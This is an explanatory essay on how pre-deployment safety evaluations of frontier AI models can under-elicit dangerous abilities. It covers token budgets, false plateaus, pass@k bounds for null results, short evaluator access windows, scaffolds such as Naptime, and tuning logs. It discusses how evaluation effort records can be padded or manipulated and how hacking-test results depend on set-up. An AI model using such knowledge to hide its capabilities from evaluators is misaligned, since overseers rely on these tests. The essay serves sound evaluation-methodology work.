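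Software engineering is a less clear case. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's coding scaffold had not clearly levelled off at the budget of 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR likewise found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million tokens. A score taken while the curve is still rising is a lower bound, but the Claude result shows that it may be very close to the true value. Outsiders who can see that an evaluator checked this with longer runs have some evidence of its care.

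UK AISI nevertheless reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 and 10 million tokens. Most of the apparent conflict with the table comes from the different starting point. Typical budgets for SWE-Bench Pro range from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, so an evaluator would miss a good deal of performance at the bottom of that range but almost none at the top. Very long runs also help on some software tasks. UK AISI cites MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

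### False plateaus

A curve can also flatten because something other than the token budget stopped the runs. Many evaluators limit turns or running time too, and a run ends at the first limit it reaches.

Turn limits can hold token use far below the stated budget. Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert these limits into tokens and got a range of 473,000 to 16 million, so five times as many turns allowed about 34 times as many tokens. An evaluator who advertised a budget of 30 million tokens but stopped every run after 50 turns would in effect be testing with about half a million. The evaluator's performance curve would be flat from there to 30 million, which would look like strong evidence that the model had reached its limit. Poor handling of long histories has a similar effect, because a model can only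 read a limited amount of text at once and loses track of earlier work unless the scaffold summarises it.

McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources for the seven benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no turn limit.

The best way to judge whether a token budget was large enough is to record why each run stopped. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run early when another model judged at least three consecutive submissions equivalent. On HealthBench this happened in practically every run, so the models used little of their 10-million-token cap. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback exhausted their budget. If failed runs keep hitting the cap, the budget was probably too small. If they end long before it, a larger cap would change little, but a different set-up might raise the score. On HealthBench, letting models resubmit answers or make separate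 attempts raised it considerably.

A curve of success against token budget can be flat because the budgets tested are too small. An evaluator who ran "The Last Ones" at 1, 5 and 20 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have recorded zero for every model at each budget. Counting how many of the 32 steps were completed gives a curve that can rise before the first full success, which is a good reason to prefer tests that give credit for partial progress.

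Plotting several models together also helps to explain a plateau. On "The Last Ones", the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off within the tested range, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limits of its ability. Newer models kept improving on the same test, so the long budget was usable, and a general time limit or a broken tool is unlikely to explain the older model's plateau. The scaffold could still have suited the newer models better. A flat curve for one model alone does not rule out any of these explanations.

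### What total spending is worth

At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60. Running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 at the average price, or $21,300 at $60 a run. Most of Irregular's runs fell in the same range, though costs varied from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. These sums are trivial for a company about to release a frontier model.

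Longer tests will cost more. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for runs on "The Last Ones", where budgets went up to 100 million tokens. At 80 cents per million tokens, a billion-token run would cost about $800, and five runs on each of 20 such tasks would cost $80,000. Longer tests therefore make faking more expensive, but they add no other obstacle to it.

An evaluator can also use a great many tokens unintentionally. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. Among the four runs on the same problem, the one with the most tokens used about twice as many as the one with the fewest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next, then stopped rising. The runs with the most tokens contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Models also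 used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, perhaps because they can't reliably recognise when a task is hopeless and stop.

Failed runs can use more tokens than successful ones, which makes a null result harder to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy*, failed repairs by OpenAI's Codex used about a third more input tokens than its successful ones, and those by Google's Gemini CLI used more than five times as many. A run that succeeds can stop, while one that fails may continue until it reaches a limit. An evaluator with a broken scaffold will therefore tend to report a large token count, regardless of how diligent it was.

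Deliberate padding would also be easy. Someone who wanted a large total could leave a 100,000-token file in the model's history, and the scaffold would send it again at every turn. After 100 turns, that would add 10 million tokens without any extra work by the model, and providers usually charge less for repeated text. Agarwal and colleagues note that reports of office workers inflating their token use, like those at Meta, are anecdotal. No published case involves a safety evaluator, but readers couldn't detect padding from the total alone.

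The token total can even be lower for the better-run evaluation. An evaluator who stops runs once the model starts repeating itself, as McFadyen and colleagues did, will use fewer tokens than one who lets them loop. If the loops would have led nowhere, stopping early loses no information and leaves more money for other tests. An outsider could detect this difference by counting repeated actions in the transcripts, but not from the token total alone.

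Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that token use tracks output only loosely in ordinary work. They followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits (saved changes to the company's code), heavy users used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as light users. When engineers doubled their usual token use, they made only about 10% more commits. Some of the extra tokens may have gone to useful work that never becomes a commit, such as research and planning, so they weren't necessarily wasted. But the result shows that token use alone is a poor guide to what was achieved.

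Token records are better evidence that a test was too small, for example because it stopped short of the burn-in, than that the evaluator was diligent. Suppose 95% of diligent evaluators and 60% of careless ones use at least the budget that a hacking test needs. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the evaluator was diligent would raise that to 61% after seeing an adequate budget. An inadequate budget would lower it to 11%, unless the evaluator had a reason like UK AISI's for keeping the cap low.

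A plateau in performance is better evidence of elicitation effort than a total token count because it shows that the evaluator looked for the point where more tokens stopped improving results. A careless team can also pay for longer runs, but its plateau is convincing only if the runs could use their full budgets, which a reader can check from the stopping reasons and turn limits. Neither a plateau nor a token log shows how good the scaffold was.

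### How large a budget is enough

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a way to choose a budget. It is the total cost of all attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. An invented example with 100 attempts and a price of 20 cents per million tokens shows how it behaves:

| Token budget per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | about $100 | about $50 |
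| 20 million | 20 | about $360 | about $18 |
| 50 million | 25 | about $825 | about $33 |

UK AISI and Irregular both found that, on their difficult tasks, the cost per success falls and then rises as the token budget for each attempt grows. With a small budget, almost every attempt ends before it can succeed, so each success carries the cost of many failures. With a very large one, the evaluator pays for long runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. They recommend looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to get the best estimate of capability without overspending.

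That advice suits someone who wants to know whether an attack is economical, but it suits a null result less well. In the example, the last five successes cost about $93 each, over five times the price at the lowest point, and a criminal who expected to steal a million dollars would readily pay that. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens would miss those successes. Ord's analysis of METR's data suggests that the gap between the most economical budget and the plateau can be much wider. He estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $0.40 per hour of equivalent human work at its most economical point and $13 at the start of its final plateau. He reads these figures off a published chart and treats his conclusions as provisional.

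Cost per success is undefined when no attempt succeeds, because the number of successes is zero. Ten failed runs at $10 each show that $100 was not enough on that occasion, but they give no estimate of how much would have been enough.

UK AISI's planned "minimum informative budgets" are more promising for null results. The institute is working to define them by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. If a minimum were published for network attacks, for example, outsiders could compare an evaluator's budget with it, and a null result from a smaller test would carry little weight.

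Estimates of human working time could give a rough first guess at a task's token budget. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, UK AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. A minute's work needed thousands of tokens, an hour's millions and a week's billions. The institute also gives a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If that describes how tokens grow with time, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a minute-long one, so the rounded figures rise too steeply and are useful only as orders of magnitude. The token counts also change with the models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest hacking tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

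A minimum set with last year's models may be too high for tasks that new models solve more efficiently, and too low for harder tasks now within their reach. To confirm that the minimum still holds, the evaluator would occasionally have to run well past it, incurring the expense it was meant to avoid. UK AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget runs. Such forecasts would work best where success rises steadily with the budget. No attack on "The Last Ones" was completed at 20 million tokens, so a forecast based on completed attacks at that budget would have had only zeros as data.

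## Repeated attempts and time spent

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two runs at the same task can go very differently. One may find a weak password within minutes while the other attacks the wrong server until the run ends. An evaluator who runs each task once will miss many things the model can do only some of the time, so evaluators repeat the runs. The number of repeats is almost as easy to report as a token count.

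An attempt can be either an independent run or a resubmission. Each independent run starts from a fresh copy of the task, with no memory of earlier runs. In a resubmission, the model submits another answer within the same run and can build on everything it has already tried. Independent runs are often scored with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

### What zero successes rule out

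If every run succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose each run has a 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 5 runs, 63.6% after 50 and 95.2% after 150. An evaluator who makes five runs would see only failures about 90% of the time. At UK AISI's average of about $10 for a long hacking run, an attacker could make 150 runs for only about $1,500.

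Whether an attacker gets 150 tries depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can repeat the search as often as they like, but the first failed attempt to break into a live network may alert the defenders, so the chance of success on a single run matters more there.

An evaluator with a null result has to reason in the other direction. If n runs all failed, the highest success rate that the failures don't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

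p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n independent attempts at a task all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is close to 3/n for large n. At any rate above the bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate per run not ruled out | Chance that this many runs would reveal a 2% ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 26% | 18.3% |
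| 50 | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 95.2% |

A reported pass@k of zero can be much weaker evidence than it seems. McFadyen and colleagues use a standard estimator, which calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With no successes, the estimate is 0% for every k. But ten failures are barely compatible with a success rate of 26% per run, and at that rate ten new attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time.

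Running many tasks can detect a low chance of success shared by all of them, but it can miss a much higher chance on a single task. Five runs of each of UK AISI's 71 hacking tasks make 355 runs. If the model had a 2% chance of success on every task, at least one run would almost certainly succeed. But if all 355 runs failed, the model could still have a 45% chance on one task and no chance on the rest. If one task stands in for the most dangerous ability, the evaluator should run that task far more often than the others.

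Readers often can't do this arithmetic because published sources leave out the numbers. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 34 did not report how many independent runs each task got, and 28 did not report how many answers the model could submit per run.

### Attempts that share a flaw

The formula for pass@k assumes that each run is a fresh chance, but a bad prompt, like a broken tool, can make every run fail. Let f be the chance that the set-up is so flawed that no run can succeed. The chance that n runs all fail, although the model would succeed with probability p in a sound set-up, is

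f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose there is a 20% chance (f) that a flaw in the set-up makes every run fail, and that each run otherwise has a 2% chance (p) of showing the ability. After 150 runs, the chance of missing the ability is about 24%, not the 4.8% given by the simple formula (1 − p)^150. More runs with the same set-up could not bring it below 20%. Making 50 runs with each of three different prompts and scaffolds would lower the chance of a miss to about 12% with roughly the same amount of computing. That assumes the three set-ups have unrelated flaws, which is doubtful if one team built them all from the same code.

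McFadyen and colleagues found that errors in their own grading tended to recur on the same questions. A language model judged the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and if a judge occasionally accepts wrong answers, more tries produce more false successes. They had two stronger models regrade a sample of submissions. The original judge had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, about 0.05%. If such errors were independent, they would add at most 0.5 percentage points after 10 tries and 4.9 after 100. But 96% of the judge's disagreements with the stronger models came from 3 of the 20 questions in the sample, so grading errors on repeated tries at those questions were far from independent.

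### More answers, or more runs

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much repeated submission helps. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In runs without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. A run counted as solved if any answer was correct. For HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit, an answer had to reach the median score.

They then used the same runs to ask whether it is better to make one long run or ten runs a tenth as long when the total number of tokens is fixed.

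| Task set | Points gained after the first answer, no feedback | Points gained after the first answer, with feedback | Success with one long run | Success with ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

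Resubmission helped on all five sets, but feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Models got 90% of the benefit of resubmission within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

How much of this gain a real person would get depends on whether they can recognise a correct answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by the first or last answer instead of the best one, success rates fell on most of the sets. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient reading five contradictory answers would not know which to trust. Feedback is realistic for hacking tests, because a hacker knows at once whether the login worked, but much less so for advice about growing a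 pathogen.

A null result is more convincing if the model could try again and was told each time that it was wrong, because the reader has less reason to suspect a one-off mistake. Such generous rules don't suit every test, though. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model that can keep answering will eventually guess right.

The last two columns of the table show that more runs are not always better. Splitting the token budget into ten short runs worked much better than using it on one long run for the two sets that need no tools, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. On the other three sets, splitting helped only near the largest budgets, once each short run had enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs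 than with one long one.

An evaluator with 100 million tokens could use them for 100 runs of 1 million each and report 100 failures on UK AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones". The zero-success formula would then put the success rate below about 3%, but that bound would not apply to the much longer runs that this attack needs.

### Inflating the count

The simplest way to inflate a count is to repeat nearly the same attempt. A large count can also mean little when nobody is trying to mislead. McFadyen and colleagues' experiment had a limit of 999 submissions, but on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of unsolved runs ended because the model had begun to repeat itself. An evaluator could truthfully report "up to 999 attempts" even if the model had only three or four ideas. Independent runs can also be nearly identical, for instance if the evaluator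 sets the model to choose its tokens with almost no randomness.

A total can also obscure how runs were distributed across tasks. Suppose an evaluator reports 10,000 runs and no sign of danger. If 9,500 were on tasks too easy to bear on the threshold and the other 500 covered 100 hard tasks, each hard task got only five runs on average.

Choosing the rule after seeing the results is the most damaging option. Humanity's Last Exam does not measure a dangerous ability, but its scores show how much the rule can change a result. A developer that had promised extra precautions at a score of 50% would fall below that threshold with one long run and above it with ten shorter runs using the same total number of tokens. The definition of "solved" can also change the result. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs solve it, which sensibly excludes flukes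 when comparing generations of models. If the true success rate is 20% per run, five runs will include at least one success 67% of the time but at least two only 26% of the time. An evaluator who adopted the stricter rule after seeing a single success could report that the task was beyond the model's reach.

Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the number of runs and the rule for success before they start, as researchers do in drug trials. As with token budgets, though, a careless evaluator can buy enough runs. At $10 a run, 150 runs of all 71 hacking tasks would cost about $106,500, which is no longer trivial, but a developer or a government could pay it. Reading the failed runs to find out whether they were really different takes much more labour than making them.

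### Running time, staff hours and calendar days

A statement that a test "took three weeks" could refer to the time the model spent working, the time skilled people spent working on the model, or the time the evaluator had access to it. These can differ greatly.

The model's running time is the least useful of these measures. An evaluator with enough computing capacity can make 150 two-hour runs in parallel in an afternoon, while another who makes them one after the other needs twelve and a half days without trying any harder. Running time also depends on server speed, so a long running time may only mean that the servers were slow.

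Running time matters when a time limit stops the model. Published TerminalBench tests allow between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task. A busy server may slow a model enough that it runs out of time on a task it would otherwise have finished. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each reply and repeated every run that hit the limit, so that slow replies would not count as failures.

Staff hours are the closest measure of the effort that evaluators can most easily skimp on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Their time is expensive. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, three specialists working for four weeks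 would cost $48,000, while five runs of all 71 hacking tasks cost about $3,550 in computing, so an evaluator who wants to save money will cut staff hours well before computing.

If reading one failed run takes half an hour, reading 355 of them takes about 178 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for five days have 120 hours in total, so they could not read every run even if they did nothing else. They would have no time left to fix the prompt and rerun the tests, which is the purpose of reading failures.

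Hours are also the hardest of these records to verify. Servers count tokens, and developers can see when they opened and closed an evaluator's account, but no comparable system counts the hours a biologist spends thinking about why a model gave a vague answer. Staff usually record their own hours on timesheets, and could easily add 100 hours that they didn't work. An outsider might check the timesheets against payroll records, code changes or message times, but even an accurate total would not show whether an expert or a novice did the work. Accounting firms have kept such records for much longer and face the same difficulty.

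### What a developer lets an evaluator do

Outside evaluators usually don't set their own testing schedule. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves both choices with the developer. The NPR article *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in which outside evaluators work without uniform rules.

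In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) offer terms for comparing what developers give external evaluators. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine these into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
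| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without refusal training and with filters off | Outline of training topics, standing instructions and tools; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data, change how it picks tokens and see the probability of each token | Also the settings in use and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
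| AL3 | Also inspect its internal states in full and fine-tune it towards goals of their own choosing | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues intend the levels to match "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice, but this is their interpretation, because the code leaves the term open. They also explain how the three kinds of access interact. An evaluator with only a few days cannot make much use of a lot of information. Seeing token probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because it reduces the number of samples needed. For example, if a test consists of questions with one-word answers, an evaluator can read a 2% chance of the right answer directly from the probabilities instead of asking 150 times. This works much less well for a hacking run with hundreds of steps,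 because no single probability describes success.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with little time usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. They can do little more than find obvious problems with existing tools. This argument assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so that a longer window means more hours of expert work. Adding people to a shorter test would only partly make up for the lost time, because some steps in elicitation have to happen in order. Evaluators run the test, read the failures, change something and run it again. If one round takes two days, a team of any size can complete ten rounds in 20 days but only two in five days.

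Usage caps can further limit how much testing fits in the time available. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares AI companies' practices, reports that Google DeepMind and xAI gave outside evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers but still capped their use, for example by requests per minute or tokens per day. If a developer allowed 500 million tokens a day and each run used 50 million, an evaluator could make 70 runs in a week, one too few to run each of UK AISI's 71 hacking tasks once.

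### How long evaluators have had

The most complete public list of access periods comes from the Substack writer miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research, and miclchen checked and corrected only some of the entries, so the list is a useful guide more than an authority. It draws on evaluators' own reports and on system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model. These are some of its entries for 2025 and 2026:

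| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
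| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Almost all of these access periods fall well short of 20 business days. They also seem to be getting shorter, from three weeks for GPT-5 to eight days for GPT-5.5, and from eight days to three for Anthropic's two Opus models. The list can't establish a trend, because different evaluators tested different abilities in GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and many developers publish no access periods at all. But UK AISI raised its token budget for hacking tests twentyfold over roughly the same period, and longer runs need more time.

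Even a number of days can be ambiguous. The 15 days and the three weeks for o3 may be the same period, if OpenAI was counting working days. Access that begins seven days before a release gives the evaluator less than seven days of testing, because the developer needs the results before releasing the model. Charnock and colleagues put UK AISI's and Apollo Research's time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at under a week.

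The Future of Life Institute reports that the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator was two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks (25 business days) for xAI's Grok 4. Charnock and colleagues, writing two months later, found no developer that appeared to have given more than 20 business days. The Grok 4 figure comes from xAI's own answer to a survey, and xAI did not name its evaluators, so nobody can check the figure with them.

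OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 shows why it helps to keep time separate from model access. According to the same survey, at least one evaluator could use a version without safety training and with filters switched off, which matches the model access in AL1. However, the evaluator had at most 15 business days, which does not match the time in AL1.

### A short window is not a lazy evaluator

If a developer gives every evaluator three days, a diligent evaluator and a careless one will both report three days. The record then has an informativeness of 1, so it should not change anyone's opinion of the evaluator, but it should change their opinion of the result. In the earlier example, a null result from a diligent evaluator left a 2.4% chance that the model had the dangerous ability. If the three-day limit raises that evaluator's miss rate from 10% to 50%, the chance rises to about 11%, through no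 fault of the evaluator.

An evaluator's response to a short testing window can show how careful it is. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo Research decided not to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. A careless evaluator would have had little reason to pass up publishing a reassuring paragraph. An evaluator that accepts three days and then reports a null result without mentioning the limit deserves more suspicion.

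This excuse is weaker for a developer that tests its own model. The company that publishes the null result also has a say over the release date, even if its testers may not. A short test is then some evidence of how much the developer wanted to find out.

Developers have reasons other than hiding results to keep outside tests short. Charnock and colleagues point out that long tests tie up the staff who oversee them and can delay a release. The model may also change during the 20 days, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. Testing earlier versions during training would ease the pressure on the final weeks. In September, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to allow this but had named no partner and set no terms of access. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that outside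 researchers would get "employee level" access. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot programme as apparently much more restrictive.

A fixed waiting period would prevent developers from choosing the length of the testing window themselves. The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a fingerprint of each new version's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The fingerprint would let the auditor confirm when the wait began and which version it covered, but the developer could still leave the model unused for most of those days.

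## Scaffolds, tools and prompt tuning

In a hacking test, the scaffold, which gives the model its tools, memory and loop, typically works like this:

1. It sends the model the task, a list of tools and the format for requesting one.
2. The model replies with a request, such as a command to scan a network.
3. The scaffold finds the request in the reply, runs the command on an isolated machine and collects the output, often cutting it short.
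4. It adds the request and the output to the record of the run, and sends the record back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

METR uses a simple loop of this kind, called ReAct, for many of its tests. In its other main scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. Commercial coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are also scaffolds. They give the model much longer standing instructions and a to-do list, and each company has optimised its tool for its own models.

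### How a scaffold can hide an ability

Small differences between scaffolds compound over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. If one mistake ends the run, the model completes the attack less than once in a thousand runs. If the scaffold reports the error and allows one more try at each step, the success rate rises to 96% per step and 27% for the whole attack. Real steps vary in difficulty, and some errors can't be undone. But the model is the same in both cases, and an evaluator who made five runs without retries would almost certainly report a null result.

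OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) states that the scaffold (OpenAI's term is "harness") can determine whether an ability shows up in a test at all. Its main example is GPT-5.5, which performed better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks, when the scaffold used compaction.

Compaction lets a run continue when its record approaches the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. The scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary of what matters, such as passwords found, machines reached and approaches that failed. In the earlier example, where each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, a model that can take in 200,000 would run out of room after 100 turns without compaction, having used about 10 million tokens, even if its budget were 100 million. If the scaffold instead drops the oldest text,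 the run can continue, but the model may lose a password it found on the third step and needs on the twentieth.

OpenAI concludes that a scaffold without compaction would under-elicit some models. OpenAI based this finding on its own tests of its own model, but the mechanism is clear and unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.5. Compaction can also go wrong. METR's list of common failures includes summaries so short that they omit something important and summaries so long that they fill the space they were supposed to free.

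### Two cases from 2024

Part of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tested whether language models could find and exploit flaws in how programs handle memory. None came close to passing, according to SC Media's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reported new results on two groups of these tests using a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and a tool for reporting its progress. Security Boulevard's *Google’s Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* (2024) describes this setup as imitating how a human security researcher works. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*.

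| Test group | Score in Meta's paper | Score with Naptime | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 20 times |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.24 | 0.76 | About 3 times |

Glazunov and Brand summarised this as an improvement of "up to 20x", which is accurate but describes only the better of the two results. The tools may not explain all of the improvement, because Naptime also made multiple independent attempts, and repeated attempts raise scores by themselves. Even so, Meta's 0.05 proved within months to be a serious underestimate of what language models could do with a buffer overflow. Glazunov and Brand did not claim that the higher scores made the models dangerous, and they thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact.

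Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, used deliberately simple agents and reported a similar jump over earlier scores on InterCode-CTF, a public set of 100 flag-finding puzzles. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) compares three designs: one with 10 steps and 10 attempts per puzzle, a ReAct loop with 5 attempts, and a ReAct loop with a planning stage and 5 attempts. As with Naptime, the results don't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of repeated attempts. Palisade also left out some puzzles, so any percentage solved depends on whether those count as failures.

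The Google team later developed Naptime into an agent called Big Sleep, which found a vulnerability in a widely used open-source project that others had already tested heavily. Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* calls this result highly experimental and says that a conventional testing program written for that target would probably have been at least as effective. Claude Mythos Preview's results on UK AISI's longest hacking tasks show how much models have improved since then, so the 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

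### When a better scaffold adds little

A new scaffold can also bring almost no gain. In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial coding tools would beat its own simpler scaffolds on software tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It then estimated the role of chance by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it probably did somewhat worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with other models.

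Some of the transcripts show possible reasons for this. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People usually work alongside these tools and correct such mistakes, but not in autonomous tests. METR acknowledged that its versions of the two tools were rough and that extra prompting might have helped moderately.

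In METR's preliminary figures, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, which suggests that the best scaffold depends on the model. It may also depend on the task, since Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds developed for a particular benchmark can outperform a general-purpose one.

These results fit with the 2024 cases if the large gains come from adding something essential that was missing, such as a debugger for a task about memory errors. Once a scaffold has the essentials, swapping it for another reputable one changes less. An evaluator still can't know in advance whether a scaffold lacks something essential. In its 2024 guidelines, METR therefore asks evaluators to run several versions and use the one that scores highest, or to justify testing only some of them.

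### What a tuning record contains

Evaluators rarely get the prompt and scaffold right at the first try, so they run some tasks, review what happened, change something and run the tasks again. A tuning log records this process. In its *Best Practice* guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, asks evaluators to record what they changed each time, why they changed it and how the change affected the results. It also asks them to keep the settings they tried and discarded, and to explain how they chose the final set-up. The Network formally excludes tests of agents from the guide, but says that the guide's practices apply to many of them.

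An invented log for a set of hacking tests might look like this:

| Change | Reason | Tuning tasks solved, out of 50 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop with a command line | Starting point | 4 | Baseline |
| Show the model its remaining tokens | Runs ended in a guess with most of the budget unspent | 7 | Keep |
| Add a debugger | The model guessed what was in the program's memory | 13 | Keep |
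| Ask for a plan before the first action | Some runs attacked the wrong machine | 12 | Discard |
| Add compaction | Long runs lost passwords found earlier | 17 | Keep |
| Reword the instructions | Two runs misread the goal | 17 | Discard |

An outsider can see from these six lines that the starting set-up would have missed three-quarters of what the final one found. Compaction added four tasks near the end, and only one later change failed to help, so further gains are quite likely. The evaluator also dropped the planning step because of a one-task difference, which could easily be chance. A report that described only the final scaffold would leave all of this out.

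The log should cover the model's settings as well as its scaffold. The network's guide mentions how much the model reasons before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers run it. The choice of provider matters because the same model can perform worse on some servers than on others, for example if a provider stores the weights at lower precision to save money. The guide suggests running a few tasks first and comparing the scores with those published by the developer or others.

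A tuning log also needs to show that the evaluator kept the tasks used for tuning apart from those that produced the final score. The guide calls a failure to separate them one of the commonest and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of about 2 to 5 tasks, on which evaluators can experiment by hand and see how the model behaves.
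- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts, tools and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they don't look at until tuning is over and which alone produces the reported score.

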